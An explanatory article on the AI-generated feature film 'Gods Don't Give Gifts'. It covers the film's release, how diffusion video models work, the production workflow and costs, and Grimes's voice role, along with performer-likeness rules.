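# Gods Don't Give Gifts: the making, release and reception of an AI-generated feature film

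## The film, its makers and how AI video works

*Gods Don't Give Gifts* is a science fiction anthology film in which generative AI, software trained on very large numbers of existing pictures, texts or sounds to produce new ones, made every image. Zack London, an American illustrator and video maker who posts online as Gossip Goblin, directed the film and co-wrote it with Jacob Batchelor. The AI company Fable produced it. The film opened in a Los Angeles cinema on Friday 4 December 2026, as CBS News reported in *First-ever fully AI movie hits theaters* (2026). That was still the only cinema showing it on 6 December. It is due to open in many cinemas across the country on 22 January 2027.

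The phrase "fully AI-generated film" concerns the picture only. Every image comes from generative models, whoever wrote, voiced, scored and edited the film.

### Setting and stories

The film is set in an era its makers call the Second Cycle of Humanity. According to the synopsis in AceShowbiz's *Zack London's Gods Don't Give Gifts Gets New Trailer* (2026), people can move a consciousness from one body to another and trade in memories, and death is no longer final. *AI Film 'Gods Don't Give Gifts' Hopes to Tap YouTube Following* (Cheng, 2026) places the stories in a dystopian future that has embraced transhumanism, the belief that people should use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind. The trade paper Variety, quoted in Stereogum's *Of Course Grimes Is In The First AI Film To Screen* (2026), called this world "horror-tinged" and noted that humanity by then "looks very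 different".

The Earth of these stories is in decline but not ruined. London told the games and technology journalist Dean Takahashi that they contain no apocalypse or dramatic collapse, and that the world bumbles along despite all the horror (Takahashi, 2026, *Grimes will star in AI film coming to theaters*).

Each of the four stories follows one character: a scientist obsessed with the next step in human evolution, an android chasing a single warm memory, a fighter caught in a rigged game, and a jaded aristocrat who wants to feel awe one last time. The musician Grimes plays an aristocrat, very probably this one. An ancient, all-knowing AI frames the stories, and a street preacher who rages against technology for overwriting humanity connects them. Since the film was made with AI, the choice of such a preacher is almost certainly deliberate. London says the stories are all about people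 using strange tools to satisfy primal needs while body and mind drift further apart.

The film runs 107 minutes and is rated R, which means that anyone under 17 needs an adult with them in American cinemas. Both facts come from AceShowbiz, an entertainment site that writes its articles with AI assistance. The site had already given the same figures two months before the opening, in *Zack London's Sci-Fi Horror Anthology 'Gods Don't Give Gifts'* (2026), so they probably come from publicity material rather than a timed screening. They are plausible, but the running time could be off by a minute or two.

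### From trailer to release

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| By 7 October 2026 | The first trailer is out, with a release date of 4 December |
| 5 November 2026 | The film's makers announce that Grimes is in the cast |
| 23 November 2026 | The Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences, which awards the Oscars, publishes its list of eligible animated features |
| 4 December 2026 | The film opens in one Los Angeles cinema |
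| 10 December 2026 | Planned last day of that run |
| 22 January 2027 | Planned wide release |

Krajewski (2026) discussed a possible Oscar bid as early as 12 October in *Gods Don't Give Gifts to nowe science fiction, za które odpowiada AI*, an article for a Polish games site. The dates of the Los Angeles engagement, 4 to 10 December, are consistent with a bid because they span seven days, the length the Academy requires for a qualifying run (a short cinema engagement held to meet its conditions for entry).

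In early November, Takahashi still expected a run in American cinemas to begin on 4 December. By that day, AceShowbiz was reporting 22 January as the new release date. CBS News described the opening as the first "major theatrical release" of a fully AI feature, but "major" overstated the scale of an opening in a single cinema. Plans for the January release were also unsettled. On a web page headed *Bring Gods Don't Give Gifts to your city*, under the Gossip Goblin name, the film's promoters bill the release as worldwide and ask fans to vote for where the film should play first.

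### Zack London and Gossip Goblin

London came to AI video from drawing. According to the notes to an interview on the podcast Dear Future, he drew dinosaurs as a child and became a "creative technologist" who combined traditional illustration with AI tools and published goblin stories daily. Social Ketchup's *Zack London is unleashing creativity with his talent to craft worlds* describes his work as fantasy world-building videos. The videos appealed as much for the growing lore of an invented place as for any one clip.

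The Irish Times' *How AI Is Changing the Culture of Creativity* (June 2024) described this early period, when London was 33 and had almost 500,000 followers online. His Instagram videos starred Fredvog, a fictional adventurer. London was reluctant to call himself an artist, at least for the AI work that had made him known. Fredvog's adventures are quite different from the feature, which CBS News calls dark and dystopian, but for both London built a world first and then set small stories inside it.

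The stories also grew longer. *The Patchwright*, a short film, runs for 20 minutes and took four months to make, according to PJ in *Gossip Goblin's Crazy Workflow for Building Original Worlds*, an undated newsletter interview. *Gossip Goblin's AI Film Gets a Theatrical Release*, a post on the blog of the software company MindStudio, mentions another short, *Pomegranate*, of about half an hour. The anthology form seems a sensible choice, because a 107-minute film with four stories and a frame story leaves less than 27 minutes for each story on average, and London had already worked at about that length. He had not made a feature, though, and at the pace of *The Patchwright*, five finished minutes a month, one this long would take about 21 months.

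The size of London's audience depends on the measure. The Irish Times figure is for followers. PJ credits *The Patchwright* with more than 10 million views and puts "200M+ views" in the headline, apparently for London's work as a whole. PJ also makes AI films and calls this one a masterpiece, so the newsletter is not a neutral source. Edward Saatchi, Fable's chief executive, had told Takahashi by 5 November that the feature's trailer had 16 million views across platforms. View counts are much higher than the number of viewers, since one person can watch many times and some platforms count a view after a few seconds or less. There is no known rate for converting any of these figures into ticket sales. They do show that London had a substantial audience of his own before a cinema was involved, which is unusual for a first-time feature director.

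### Fable and Edward Saatchi

Fable began in virtual reality. Saatchi had co-founded Oculus Story Studio, a Facebook unit that made short films for headsets, and after Facebook closed it in 2017, he and several colleagues started Fable. Their best-known piece from those years is *Wolves in the Walls*, a virtual reality version of a children's book by Neil Gaiman and Dave McKean, which won an Emmy in 2019. The company then turned to AI, and in 2023 it showed AI-generated episodes of the cartoon *South Park*, made without the permission of the show's owners, to demonstrate its software. That work led to Showrunner, a service that generates scenes or episodes of an animated series from users' written descriptions. Amazon invested in the company in 2025.

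Later that year Fable took on an AI restoration of *The Magnificent Ambersons*, Orson Welles's 1942 film. The studio, RKO, had cut about 43 minutes from the film and later destroyed the footage, so Fable planned to recreate the missing scenes rather than restore them. It would work with the filmmaker Brian Rose, who had spent years reconstructing the scenes from the surviving records. Living actors would perform them, and AI would then give the actors the faces and voices of the original cast. Fable did not own the rights and presented the work as non-commercial. Welles's estate complained that nobody had consulted it.

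Making *Gods Don't Give Gifts* is in one respect easier than recreating scenes from *Ambersons*, because London's world has no original that viewers can compare it with. Anyone can compare a recreated *Ambersons* scene with the surviving 88 minutes and see where the face or the lighting is wrong.

Saatchi says he had worked with London for quite a long time, then proposed a feature because the field had matured. He told Takahashi that he held the first AI film festival in 2022 and argued even then that once AI tools became commodities, only artistic vision would matter. This is a slightly odd position for the head of an AI company, since it implies that the value isn't in the software. But it explains the partnership, because if everyone can rent much the same models, a company like Fable needs a director people already want to watch.

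London directed the film, but accounts differ on Fable's role. Takahashi writes that Fable helped to make it, AceShowbiz named Fable as its distributor in October, and Stereogum reported in November that London was distributing it independently.

### How a model turns words or a picture into a clip

A generative video model is an AI system that produces moving images from a text description, a still picture or both. Most current models use a method called diffusion. To train one, engineers compress each clip in a huge collection of captioned videos into a smaller block of numbers. They add random noise to the block, sometimes a little and sometimes enough to hide the clip completely, and have a neural network estimate the noise. They then adjust the network slightly to reduce its error. After many rounds, the network can remove noise in a way that leaves something resembling real footage.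 Because the network also receives the captions during training, a text description can influence the video it produces.

To make a new clip, the software starts with a block of pure noise. Guided by the user's text, the network removes the noise gradually, usually over a few dozen steps. Broad shapes and movements tend to settle first and fine texture last. A decoder then expands the block into full-size frames. The program does not play back stored clips, and unlike ordinary computer animation, it does not use a three-dimensional set with a camera inside it.

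When a video starts from a still, the picture is the first frame, and the network has to generate later frames that follow from it. This gives a filmmaker much more control, because the costume, the lighting and the face can be right before anything moves.

The clips are short mainly because longer ones require far more computation. To keep motion coherent, the network must relate every part of the clip to every other part, across time as well as across the frame. At the compression settings of HunyuanVideo, a model that the Chinese company Tencent released openly in 2024, five seconds of video at 1280 by 720 pixels and 24 frames a second becomes about 108,000 small patches. Comparing each patch with every other takes about 11.7 billion comparisons, and the network repeats them in layer after layer, at every step. Ten seconds of video has twice as many patches and requires four times as many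 comparisons, about 46.7 billion. Engineers have ways to reduce this computation, but it still rises steeply with length.

Clips are also short because much of the training material consists of single shots that last a few seconds, so a model has few longer examples to learn from. A user can get round the limit by using the last frame of one clip as the first frame of the next, but small errors build up, and after several clips colours shift and faces lose detail. In 2025 Google's Veo 3 produced eight-second clips, and by early 2026 Kling 3.0, from the Chinese company Kuaishou, could produce fifteen-second ones. Filling 107 minutes would take at least 803 eight-second clips or 428 fifteen-second clips, and in practice far more, because filmmakers discard many attempts and trim the ones they keep.

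Shots in modern films often last under five seconds, so a model that can generate eight-second clips is adequate for most purposes. Cutting from one shot to the next is a harder problem.

When a film cuts from a woman's face to the same woman crossing a street, the audience has to believe she is one person. This takes no effort with an actor, but a video model by default carries nothing over from one clip to the next. Each run starts from new random noise with only the user's instructions to guide it, and a written description fits many people. Two runs of "a thin man of sixty with a brass jaw" will very likely produce two different faces. The coat, the room and the position of the window will very likely change too.

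To keep a character looking the same from shot to shot, filmmakers can start every shot from stills of that character, give the model reference pictures along with the text, or train a small add-on to the model on images of one face. These methods help but don't fully solve the problem. A portrait from the front doesn't show the back of the head, so when the character turns round the model has to generate it, and the result may differ each time. Small details such as scars, tattoos and the exact pattern of a piece of machinery are especially likely to change, which is awkward in a story full of altered bodies.

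The anthology form helps here too, because each lead has to stay recognisable for less than half an hour. Only the characters who link the stories, such as the preacher, have to stay recognisable throughout the film.

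## How the film was made

The crew made *Gods Don't Give Gifts* in much the same order as a conventional animated feature. London and Batchelor wrote a script, the team designed places and characters, and actors recorded their lines. AI models then generated the moving shots, and an editor assembled them.

The makers showed this process in a behind-the-scenes film on YouTube. *Grimes is starring in an AI-generated movie* (Popular AI, 2026) describes the crew's methods, based on an account of that film by the visual effects site VFXwire. London doesn't appear to have named the software used for the feature, but he gave PJ a detailed list for his earlier short, *The Patchwright*. The tools for the feature were probably much the same, because the two productions were close in time. The crew made one long scene of the short before Google released the image editor Nano Banana Pro in November 2025,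 and London says the feature took a year, so work on it must have begun at about that time. But video models improve every few months, so London may have switched tools during production.

| Step | People named on the feature | Tools and methods on *The Patchwright* |
|---|---|---|
| Script | Zack London, Jacob Batchelor | No tool named |
| Still pictures | No one named | Midjourney, then Nano Banana |
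| Voices | Ben Kersley, Sam Dale, Victor Tapia, Grimes and others | Human actors |
| Moving shots | Alexandru Mihai, animation lead | Kling |
| Matching lips to speech | Razvan Ilinca, editor | Sync, plus recutting |
| Editing | Razvan Ilinca | No tool named |
| Sound effects | Marian Balan | Custom effects, no tool named |
| Music | No one named | Human composers, with some AI music |

### Script and world

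London and Batchelor already had material to work with. Before starting *The Patchwright*, London had spent 11 months making two or three episodes a week set in the same invented universe, or roughly 95 to 145 in total. By then he had tens of thousands of images, a cast of established characters, an alphabet and a language. PJ thinks this material contributed more to the short than any software did. The feature very likely drew on it too.

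A writer working this way has unusual freedom over what to put in a scene. In one part of the feature, a man and a mollusc fight to the death in a virtual world, according to Inquisitr's *Fable Studios' AI film 'Gods Don't Give Gifts'* (2026). In live action, that would require an expensive creature and a lot of stunt work. With a video model, the mollusc costs about as much to generate as two people talking at a table, who may well be harder to get right because their lips have to match the words.

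The script could also change late. London and Batchelor rewrote an existing part around Grimes after she agreed to appear. On a conventional production, that change might have required new costumes or a rebuilt digital character.

### Designing places and characters

Every picture in *The Patchwright* began in Midjourney, a program that generates still images from text and other images. London chose version 7 over the newer version 8.1, which he found "sanitized". Midjourney lets users build a profile of their own taste, which influences every image they ask for. London combined several profiles with mood boards and sample pictures in the style he wanted, and didn't rely much on clever wording.

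The team sorted the short's settings by altitude, from a corporate penthouse down through an airship and a city in midair to the street and a food market. For each place, it first made a few key pictures to establish the light and tone. It then used Nano Banana to produce the views in between, so that the light changed gradually on the way down. London told PJ that "no image starts in nano banana". He uses it in place of Photoshop to change existing pictures, and thinks pictures started there look generic.

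These models tend to produce generic pictures. A request for an interrogation room usually produces grey walls and a plain table. London's team wanted a panopticon, a building laid out so that one guard can watch everybody, and made a circular room with a structure overlooking it. The team used Nano Banana to combine pictures of heavy concrete-style chairs into furniture for the room. It also designed the hero's kettle and a creature in a jar on his shelf. Very little of this work reached the final cut.

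The team made separate reference pictures of the characters in close-up, medium view and full length, and from behind, rather than relying on a single reference sheet. It then chose the pictures each shot needed. The views from behind deal fairly directly with the back-of-the-head problem.

A shot in *The Patchwright* of the hero walking through the food market, seen from behind, shows how the parts fit together. The team had imagined the market as a hazy, wet mixture of Hong Kong, Bangkok and a night market in Kowloon, and had made pictures of it empty in Midjourney. It used Nano Banana to combine these with the rear view of the hero and a picture of a butcher into one still. The team then gave the video model that still as a starting point, along with a written instruction, or prompt, describing the action, and later added the noise of the market.

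### Recording the voices

For the feature, the crew recorded the actors before writing the prompt for a shot. The recording fixed how long a line lasted and where the stress fell, so the crew knew when a gesture should come. Conventional animators usually record first for the same reason.

Recording the voices first has another advantage when AI makes the pictures. Some video models can generate speech along with the image, but a character's voice might then change from clip to clip, as the face might. A human actor's voice stays the same however much the picture varies, which probably helps the audience a good deal in recognising a character across a cut.

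London says that human actors performed all the voices in the feature. He had also used human voices for every audible line of *The Patchwright*, in which an American former opera singer and disc jockey voices the hero. The production found its female voices through a British casting website and gave most minor parts to friends. PJ considers synthetic voices, such as those from ElevenLabs, acceptable when money is short but says they still can't match a good actor.

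The actors could record from different places. When Grimes recorded at home in Los Angeles, London joined from Stockholm, and the editor and sound engineer joined from Romania.

### From still to moving shot

Mihai, who led the film's animation, says the crew knows where the camera will go and what the character wants before it generates anything. The crew gathers reference pictures and works out the blocking, meaning where each character stands and moves, and only then writes the prompt.

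For *The Patchwright*, London animated the stills in Kling, which he found more detailed and easier to control than its rivals. PJ describes the short as made "frame by frame", which almost certainly means that the team prepared an opening frame for each shot and had Kling generate the rest, not that somebody drew every frame.

With newer tools, a user supplies several pictures of a character and a place, and the model composes the shot, or sometimes a whole sequence of shots. This is quicker, but London avoids these tools because he wants to decide where the camera is and how it moves, according to MindStudio's summary of his interviews. PJ estimates that this choice added a few months to the work on the short. The estimate may be too high, since the whole production took four months, but it is plausible that composing every opening frame by hand takes longer and gives more control over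 the framing.

The crew then chooses among takes, and may reject one just for a mistimed gesture or a glance in the wrong direction.

A model that usually gets any one detail right can still produce mostly unusable clips, because each clip has to be right in several ways at once. Suppose a shot needs the right face, a well-timed gesture, a correct glance and stable scenery, and the model has a 70% chance of getting each one right. If the four are independent, about 24% of clips will pass, so the crew will need about four attempts on average. With two characters and six requirements, the pass rate falls to about 12%, and the average rises to eight or nine attempts. These percentages are illustrative, since the crew has not published its own rate.

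### Correcting errors

The team behind *The Patchwright* corrected as much as it could in the still images before animating them. The hardest scene was a nine-minute interrogation between two men, which takes up almost half the film. It shows the same room from hundreds of angles, and each new image could put the furniture or the cables in a different place. Editing models at the time could not keep track of such details. For each angle in turn, team members drew on the image by hand, adding arrows and marking where a cable left the wall, then gave it back to Nano Banana with a written request to show that spot again.

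The same approach works for a face that has changed. The team can put the right face in the opening frame and generate the clip again. This works less well when the error appears halfway through a clip, because the opening frame was already correct. In that case, the team can end the clip before the error or generate it again.

For some of the speaking parts in *The Patchwright*, London corrected the lip movement with Sync, a program that alters the mouth in an existing clip to fit a recording. The crew first had to cut the clip and the audio so that the speech and the mouth almost lined up, and Sync then extended the movement slightly. On the feature, Ilinca recut either the picture or the sound when a clip didn't match the voice. Editors of dubbed films have long used similar techniques, such as showing the listener while the speaker finishes a sentence.

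### Editing, sound and finishing

The editor has more responsibility here than on most films. In live action, a crew films the actors in the same room under the same lights, so two shots from one scene already have a lot in common. Clips from a video model don't start with that in common. London described the difficulty to PJ as directing with "No set. No there there." A director can write storyboards and notes for each shot, but nobody sees whether the shots work together as a scene until an editor joins them.

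Colour normally takes a lot of work at this stage, because a colourist adjusts each shot to match its neighbours. London's team had already done about 90% of that work on *The Patchwright* by putting the intended colours into the stills, so at the end it only needed to even out differences between shots and strengthen some dull passages.

London also refused to use upscalers, programs that enlarge a picture and add detail to make it look sharper. He found that they exaggerated errors and oversharpened skin while smoothing away the small mechanical details he liked. Avoiding them was easier to justify for a short watched online than it would be for a feature on a cinema screen, where softness is much more obvious, and it isn't clear whether he kept to the rule. He added film grain, a fine random texture like that of photographic film, because AI pictures otherwise looked too clean and waxy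 to him.

Balan supplied sound effects for the feature as a Foley artist, someone who performs everyday sounds such as footsteps and rustling cloth to fit the picture. Two AI-generated clips of a street may differ slightly in light and buildings, but viewers are more likely to accept them as one place if the same footsteps and market noise continue across the cut.

The feature may differ from the short in its music. London says people made the feature's music, whereas *The Patchwright* mixed commissioned and AI-generated music. Perhaps he had more money for composers this time, or perhaps he wanted to be able to say that AI supplied only the pictures, which would help him answer critics who call the film machine-made.

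### People, hours and money

About 31 people worked on the feature, by London's count, and the team worked 60-hour weeks for a year. *First Theatrical AI Movie 'Gods Don't Give Gifts' Just Premiered* (Camp, 2026) lists a co-writer, voice actors, composers, Foley artists, editors and animators among them.

If all 31 people had worked 60 hours a week for 52 weeks, they would have worked 96,720 hours in total, or about 15 hours for every second of the finished film. If the average shot lasts five seconds, the film has about 1,280 shots, and each would have taken about 75 hours.

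The true total is probably much lower than the 97,000-hour ceiling. A voice actor with a supporting part may need only a few days, and composers and Foley artists do most of their work once there is something to watch. Hardly anyone works all 52 weeks of a year. London's remark most likely describes a core group. If ten people worked 60 hours a week for 50 weeks and the other 21 averaged 200 hours each, the total would be 34,200 hours, about a third of the ceiling. This split is a guess, but a total of about that size seems more likely than 97,000.

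The figures come from London's own interviews, not production records, and he has a reason to emphasise the effort because he was answering the idea that he "clicked a button and out came a movie". But the figures probably leave out the years he spent building his world before the feature began.

Even the lower estimate is hard to reconcile with the dismissive view of the work. Dellinger (2026), in *Grimes Shows Off Her Acting Chops in New AI Movie*, writes that the film seems to have added Grimes "with a couple of new prompts". This understates the crew's work, which included recording her and rewriting the part. Dellinger is more convincing about which jobs are missing. Successful films by other YouTube creators employed costume artists, prop teams and set dressers. London's crew still needed people to design clothes and objects, but not to sew or build them.

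The 107-minute film took a year to make, a pace of about nine finished minutes a month, up from five for *The Patchwright*. Better models and a bigger team may each account for some of the difference.

No budget appears to be public, but a rough calculation suggests that wages would far exceed the cost of generating video. At an assumed $25 an hour, 34,200 hours of work would cost $855,000, and the full 96,720 hours about $2.4 million. In late 2025 Google charged software developers 40 cents for each second of video from its Veo 3 model. At that price, the video would have cost about $26,000 if the crew generated ten seconds for every second it kept, or about $128,000 if it generated fifty. Kling's prices are different, and some of the team may have worked for little or nothing, so these figures are not an estimate of the actual budget. But the gap between wages and video costs helps to explain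 why a crew can afford to throw away so many takes, at a few dollars each.

### The comparison with CGI

London calls the method "a new form of CGI", or computer-generated imagery, which lets the team do things that would otherwise be "prohibitively expensive". This is a reasonable description of the technology's purpose, because filmmakers have used CGI for decades to show things they could not build or photograph, and London uses AI to do the same. Both methods also require people to design a world and assemble the results. Cheng notes that studios already use AI for some effects work, so the two overlap in practice.

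Conventional CGI and AI video generation differ most in how much a director can specify. In conventional CGI, artists build a three-dimensional model of a character and give it a digital skeleton. Animators pose the skeleton at chosen moments, and other artists place virtual lights and a virtual camera. The software then calculates the picture from all of this.

| What the director wants to control | Conventional CGI | London's method |
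|---|---|---|
| A character's appearance | One digital model serves every shot | The crew prepares a still for each shot |
| The camera | An artist sets its position and path exactly | The still sets the starting position, and the prompt describes the move |
| Movement and expression | Animators set the poses and timing | The video model generates them, and the crew accepts or rejects the clip |
| Light | Artists place virtual lamps | The still sets the light, and the video model continues it |
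| A small correction | An artist changes one setting and leaves the rest alone | The crew edits the still or generates a new clip, which may alter other things |

If a director likes a shot but wants the character to turn her head half a second later, a CGI animator can move the turn and leave the face, coat and room as they were. London's crew can ask for a later turn, but the new clip may lose something they liked, such as the character's expression, or introduce a mistake, such as a cable in the wrong place.

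CGI artists do not control everything either. When they simulate water or smoke, they set the wind and the thickness of the liquid, and the software works out where each drop goes. This comparison supports London's case for backgrounds and weather, where the difference is one of degree. It is less convincing for acting, because animators usually decide how a leading character looks at someone, and in London's method the video model produces that look. The video model also learned from existing footage how people move, which a conventional animation program does not need to do.

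London's own comparison of AI to "wet clay" seems more accurate than the comparison to CGI. He told PJ that the material does not behave as its user wants and that the work involves staying open to happy accidents. People chose the film's words, voices, settings and opening frames, and they decided which clips to keep, but they had much less control over what happened between one opening frame and the next. Steven Zeitchik, an editor at The Hollywood Reporter, told CBS News that filmmaking may be moving from a human using a tool to "the machine driving the train", which goes too far as a description of this film.

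Popular AI makes a similar comparison with Pixar's *Luca*, in which animators posed the characters to create their gestures and expressions during an argument. In a clip from London's film, Grimes's aristocrat berates a dealer and stalks off with a faceless guard. Grimes decided how to deliver the lines, but it is much harder to say who decided how the aristocrat turns to leave. Mihai's team may have asked for the turn and picked the best version, but the video model generated the movement.

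## Grimes's part and her record with AI

Grimes voices Zayinth Alda, the aristocrat in that clip. She is the Canadian singer and producer Claire Boucher, best known for the electronic pop albums *Visions* (2012) and *Art Angels* (2015). She has written songs about AI since 2018, and in 2023 she let strangers sing with an AI copy of her voice, so London had good reason to think she might say yes.

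### The character and the clip

The publicity description, which Takahashi repeats, calls Alda a disaffected "NiiroCore aristocrat" and the niece of Caen Halvorith, who invented the Substrate Migration Protocol. Philosophers and AI researchers use "substrate" for whatever a mind runs on, such as a brain or a computer, so the protocol is presumably what lets people in the film change bodies. Alda goes to the slums of East Cinder to see a dealer in dreamspools, which are probably recorded dreams, since people in this world trade memories.

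mxdwn Movies' *AI-Generated Movie Includes Performance By Grimes* (2026) describes Alda in the clip as pompous and "dressed in a skeletal fashion", and she has a mechanical-looking mask. Dellinger says the YouTuber Mike Majlak appears with her, perhaps as the dealer. Despite the strange names, this is a fairly ordinary scene in which a rich customer is rude to someone who sells her something like a drug. It suits London's theme. In a statement quoted in AceShowbiz's *Grimes Voices Zayinth Alda in AI-Generated Film* (2026), he said the film is about what happens to "ordinary human hungers and instincts" when physical limits start to disappear.

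London also said that "we created the character of Zayinth Alda for her", which doesn't quite agree with the idea that an existing part was rewritten. The timing supports the account of a rewrite. Grimes followed London on X and praised some of his work there, and he then asked if she wanted to star in one of his projects. Her post and his were made about 15 minutes apart on 16 March 2026, according to the timestamps in their ID numbers. By then the crew had probably been working for about four months, so a script with a suitable part very likely existed. London may have meant only that the name, the manner and the mask were new.

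### Star, cameo or voice part

Grimes recorded Alda's lines, helped to design the mask and let the filmmakers use her likeness. Her voice is the only part of her appearance in the film that an AI model didn't produce, according to mxdwn Movies.

Stereogum mocked the casting and asked whether a cameo in an AI film requires any performing or just typing a name into a prompt. Grimes did perform, but only with her voice. No account mentions the crew filming or scanning her, and Dellinger infers that she was never in front of a camera, so reports of a brief physical appearance are almost certainly mistaken. Apparently nobody else acted out Alda's movements either, whereas Fable had planned to use living actors for *The Magnificent Ambersons*.

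Sources disagree on whether Grimes has a starring role or a cameo. Takahashi's headline says she "will star", although the article itself calls her "part of the cast". Dellinger, mxdwn Movies and Popular AI call the part a cameo. A cameo is more likely, because the publicity describes a single visit to a dealer and the part could still be rewritten months into production. The main reason to think she stars is that her character, Alda, resembles the jaded aristocrat who leads one of the four stories. If Alda is that aristocrat, she could be on screen for much of a story lasting up to 27 minutes, which is too long for a cameo. The repeated use of "cameo" makes it somewhat more likely that she is a second, minor aristocrat. In either case, "voices", the verb in AceShowbiz's headline, describes what Grimes did better than "stars" or "appears".

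Using a famous face also makes the crew's job harder, because viewers can compare Alda with photographs of Grimes. The mask may help if it covers much of her face, because the video model would then have less of Grimes's likeness to reproduce accurately.

### What using a likeness requires

A performer who lends her face to a film like this needs to settle at least whether she consents, what the producer may do with the face, what she earns and how the film credits her. Ordinary acting contracts cover these points too, but a producer who wants a new scene has to ask the actor back, which gives the actor some protection. A producer using generative AI may need only a few pictures of the performer to make a new scene.

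In the United States, the most detailed rules come from SAG-AFTRA, the union for screen actors and other performers. Members ratified its current contract for films and television drama on 4 June 2026, with 91.42% of returned ballots in favour, according to SAG-AFTRA's *More AI Protections. Enhanced Scale Compensation. A Path to One Pension* (2026). The contract runs for four years instead of the usual three.

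The contract treats digital replicas and synthetic performers differently. A digital replica is a computer-made version of a real performer's voice or likeness. A synthetic performer looks human but does not replicate any particular performer. One example of a synthetic performer is Tilly Norwood, an AI-generated "actress" with a feature film in development, according to PYMNTS's *An AI With No Body Just Landed a Movie Deal*. Alda's face is a digital replica because it reproduces Grimes's.

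The studios have stated that they do not intend to use a synthetic performer in a human role unless it would bring "significant additional value" to the film, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Reveals Details of 4-Year Agreement With Studios*. This is fairly weak, since it only expresses an intention and a producer could call almost any saving or visual effect valuable. The contract also adds a restriction on digital replicas.

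The basic rules on replicas date from the union's 2023 contract. The 2026 contract very probably keeps them, because the union's president, Sean Astin, describes it as building on the gains of 2023. Under those rules, a producer must get the performer's consent, and the request must include a reasonably specific description of the intended use, so "any purpose, forever" would not be specific enough. Use in another film requires separate consent.

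Pay depends on how the producer makes the replica. If the producer scans an actor already working on the film, it must pay the actor for the number of days the replica's scenes would have taken to perform in person. If the producer instead uses existing material, such as photographs, to build a replica of someone it has not hired for the role, the two sides negotiate a fee.

Alda doesn't fit either case neatly, since London cast Grimes in the role but apparently did not scan her. The 2023 rules were written on the assumption that a producer would either employ an actor in person or copy someone who wasn't there, but Grimes supplied a real voice for a generated face. If more films do this, the union will probably need a clearer rule.

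Other SAG-AFTRA contracts have similar terms. The union's 2025 contracts for commercials require 48 hours' notice before a performer works on the creation or use of a replica, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025). In October 2026, members ratified new contracts for animation on television and basic cable (Ray, 2026). These also expand AI protections (Lang, 2026), but they don't cover films made for cinemas.

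All of these contracts bind only producers who have signed them, and there is no public sign that the makers of *Gods Don't Give Gifts* have. A 2024 California law, AB 2602, applies more widely. It can cancel a contract clause that allows a replica to do work the performer would otherwise have done in person. PYMNTS explains that the clause remains valid if the performer had a lawyer or a union when agreeing to it, or if it describes the intended uses reasonably specifically. The law is therefore most useful to an unknown actor who signs a vague contract alone. Grimes, who has a spokesperson and long experience of the music business, is less likely to need it.

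### What is known about Grimes's own terms

Most of Grimes's agreement with the filmmakers is private. Popular AI, citing Variety, reports that London and Grimes's spokesperson said she authorised the use of her likeness without payment.

| Term | SAG-AFTRA's film contract | What is known about Grimes |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | The performer agrees to a reasonably specific use | She agreed to the use of her likeness |
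| Later use | Another film requires separate consent | Not public |
| Pay | Pay for equivalent days, or a negotiated fee | Nothing for her likeness; any fee for the recording is not public |
| Credit | A cast list names performers and their roles | Publicity names her as Alda |

If she also recorded her lines for free, the production is unlikely to be under a SAG-AFTRA contract, because those contracts set minimum pay that members can't simply waive.

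The biggest gap concerns later use. If London wanted Alda in a sequel, his crew could generate new shots from the pictures it already has, without involving Grimes. For new lines, it could ask Grimes to record again or use a copy of her voice, as musicians have been able to do since 2023. There is little technical obstacle, so her control depends almost entirely on what she agreed to. She may have limited her permission to this one film, or she may have trusted London and left later use open.

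Grimes can afford to be more relaxed about this than most actors can, because the part brings her publicity just before a new album and she doesn't rely on acting for a living. An actor who does would be unwise to treat her deal as a model. Popular AI points out that a producer who can generate the physical side of a role may book actors for fewer days, so the fee for using an actor's face may have to replace some of the lost wages. If well-known people let producers use their faces for free, other performers will find it harder to ask for that fee.

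The film's makers predict in the production notes that more animated films made with AI will pair a performer's likeness with a recorded voice, and that these performers will include athletes and musicians as well as actors. This seems likely, although the makers have an interest in promoting the idea. Recording at home takes much less of a celebrity's time than days on a set, and the marketing can still use a famous face, as it has with Grimes.

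### Early AI songs and projects

Grimes was interested in AI as a subject before she used it as a tool. In November 2018 she released "We Appreciate Power", a song with the musician HANA. She said it was written from the viewpoint of a girl group that makes propaganda for AI, according to Bad Feeling Magazine's *Grimes drops first single "We Appreciate Power"*. She joked that future AI overlords would see that listeners had supported the message and be "less likely to delete your offspring".

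In 2020 Grimes made a lullaby with Endel, a company whose app generates soothing background sound. In December 2021 she released "A Drug From God", the first track from NPC, which Dazed called her AI girl group. It is unclear how much of NPC's music came from AI and how much was ordinary pop sung by fictional characters. TIME reported in 2023 that she had also made a chatbot of herself and used AI to make visual art.

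### The 2023 voice offer

On Sunday 23 April 2023, Grimes invited the public to use AI to make songs in her voice, in return for half the proceeds. Prakash (2023) reported the offer the next day in *'Feel free'*. Other artists and record labels were then trying to stop people from imitating famous singers without permission, and an anonymous musician had just had a viral hit with fake vocals by Drake and The Weeknd. Grimes could make the offer easily because she had no record label to object. She said it was the same deal she would make with any artist she worked with.

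Within days she had also released Elf.Tech, software that changed the singing voice in an uploaded recording to sound like hers while keeping the tune, words and timing. Users still had to write and perform something themselves, rather than asking a computer to generate a song.

The terms applied to commercial releases and gave Grimes half of the royalties from the recording. The split did not affect songwriters' royalties, which are separate. She set one limit, warning that she might have songs with extremely toxic lyrics taken down.

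If a song in Grimes's AI voice were streamed a million times, it would earn $4,000 at an assumed $4 per thousand streams. If the distributor kept 10%, Grimes and the musician who released the song would split the remaining $3,600 and get $1,800 each. Two musicians who shared their half equally would get $900 each. With 10,000 streams, which is more realistic for an unknown musician, the song would earn $40 and Grimes would get $18.

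So the offer could pay her well only if somebody had a hit or thousands of people released songs. It also took her very little work, since she didn't have to write or record anything. Half was a lot for musicians to pay for a synthetic voice when they could get an anonymous one for much less, so they were paying for her name and for permission to use it.

Some professionals took up the offer. The Australian producer Kito released "Cold Touch", which credits GrimesAI as the singer. Grimes liked some of the songs a great deal, and TIME quotes her reaction as "Oh, sick, I might get to live forever". She spoke of wanting to "open-source" her identity, a term for software that anyone may use and change. But she also became a little anxious when she felt the copy was starting to rival her own work, according to *BASE REALITY*, a Pirate Wires interview with her from that year. It is unclear how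 much money the project made.

Pirate Wires exaggerated when it credited Grimes with almost single-handedly starting a new era of music. The American musician Holly Herndon had already released a public AI version of her own voice, Holly+, in 2021. Grimes's offer was important mainly because she was much more famous and stated a simple price.

The film almost reverses the 2023 arrangement, in which other people performed and software provided Grimes's voice. In the film, her recorded voice is the only part of the performance known to come from a person, and software provides the rest. Grimes earned more if one of the 2023 songs became a hit, but she has no known share of the film's income.

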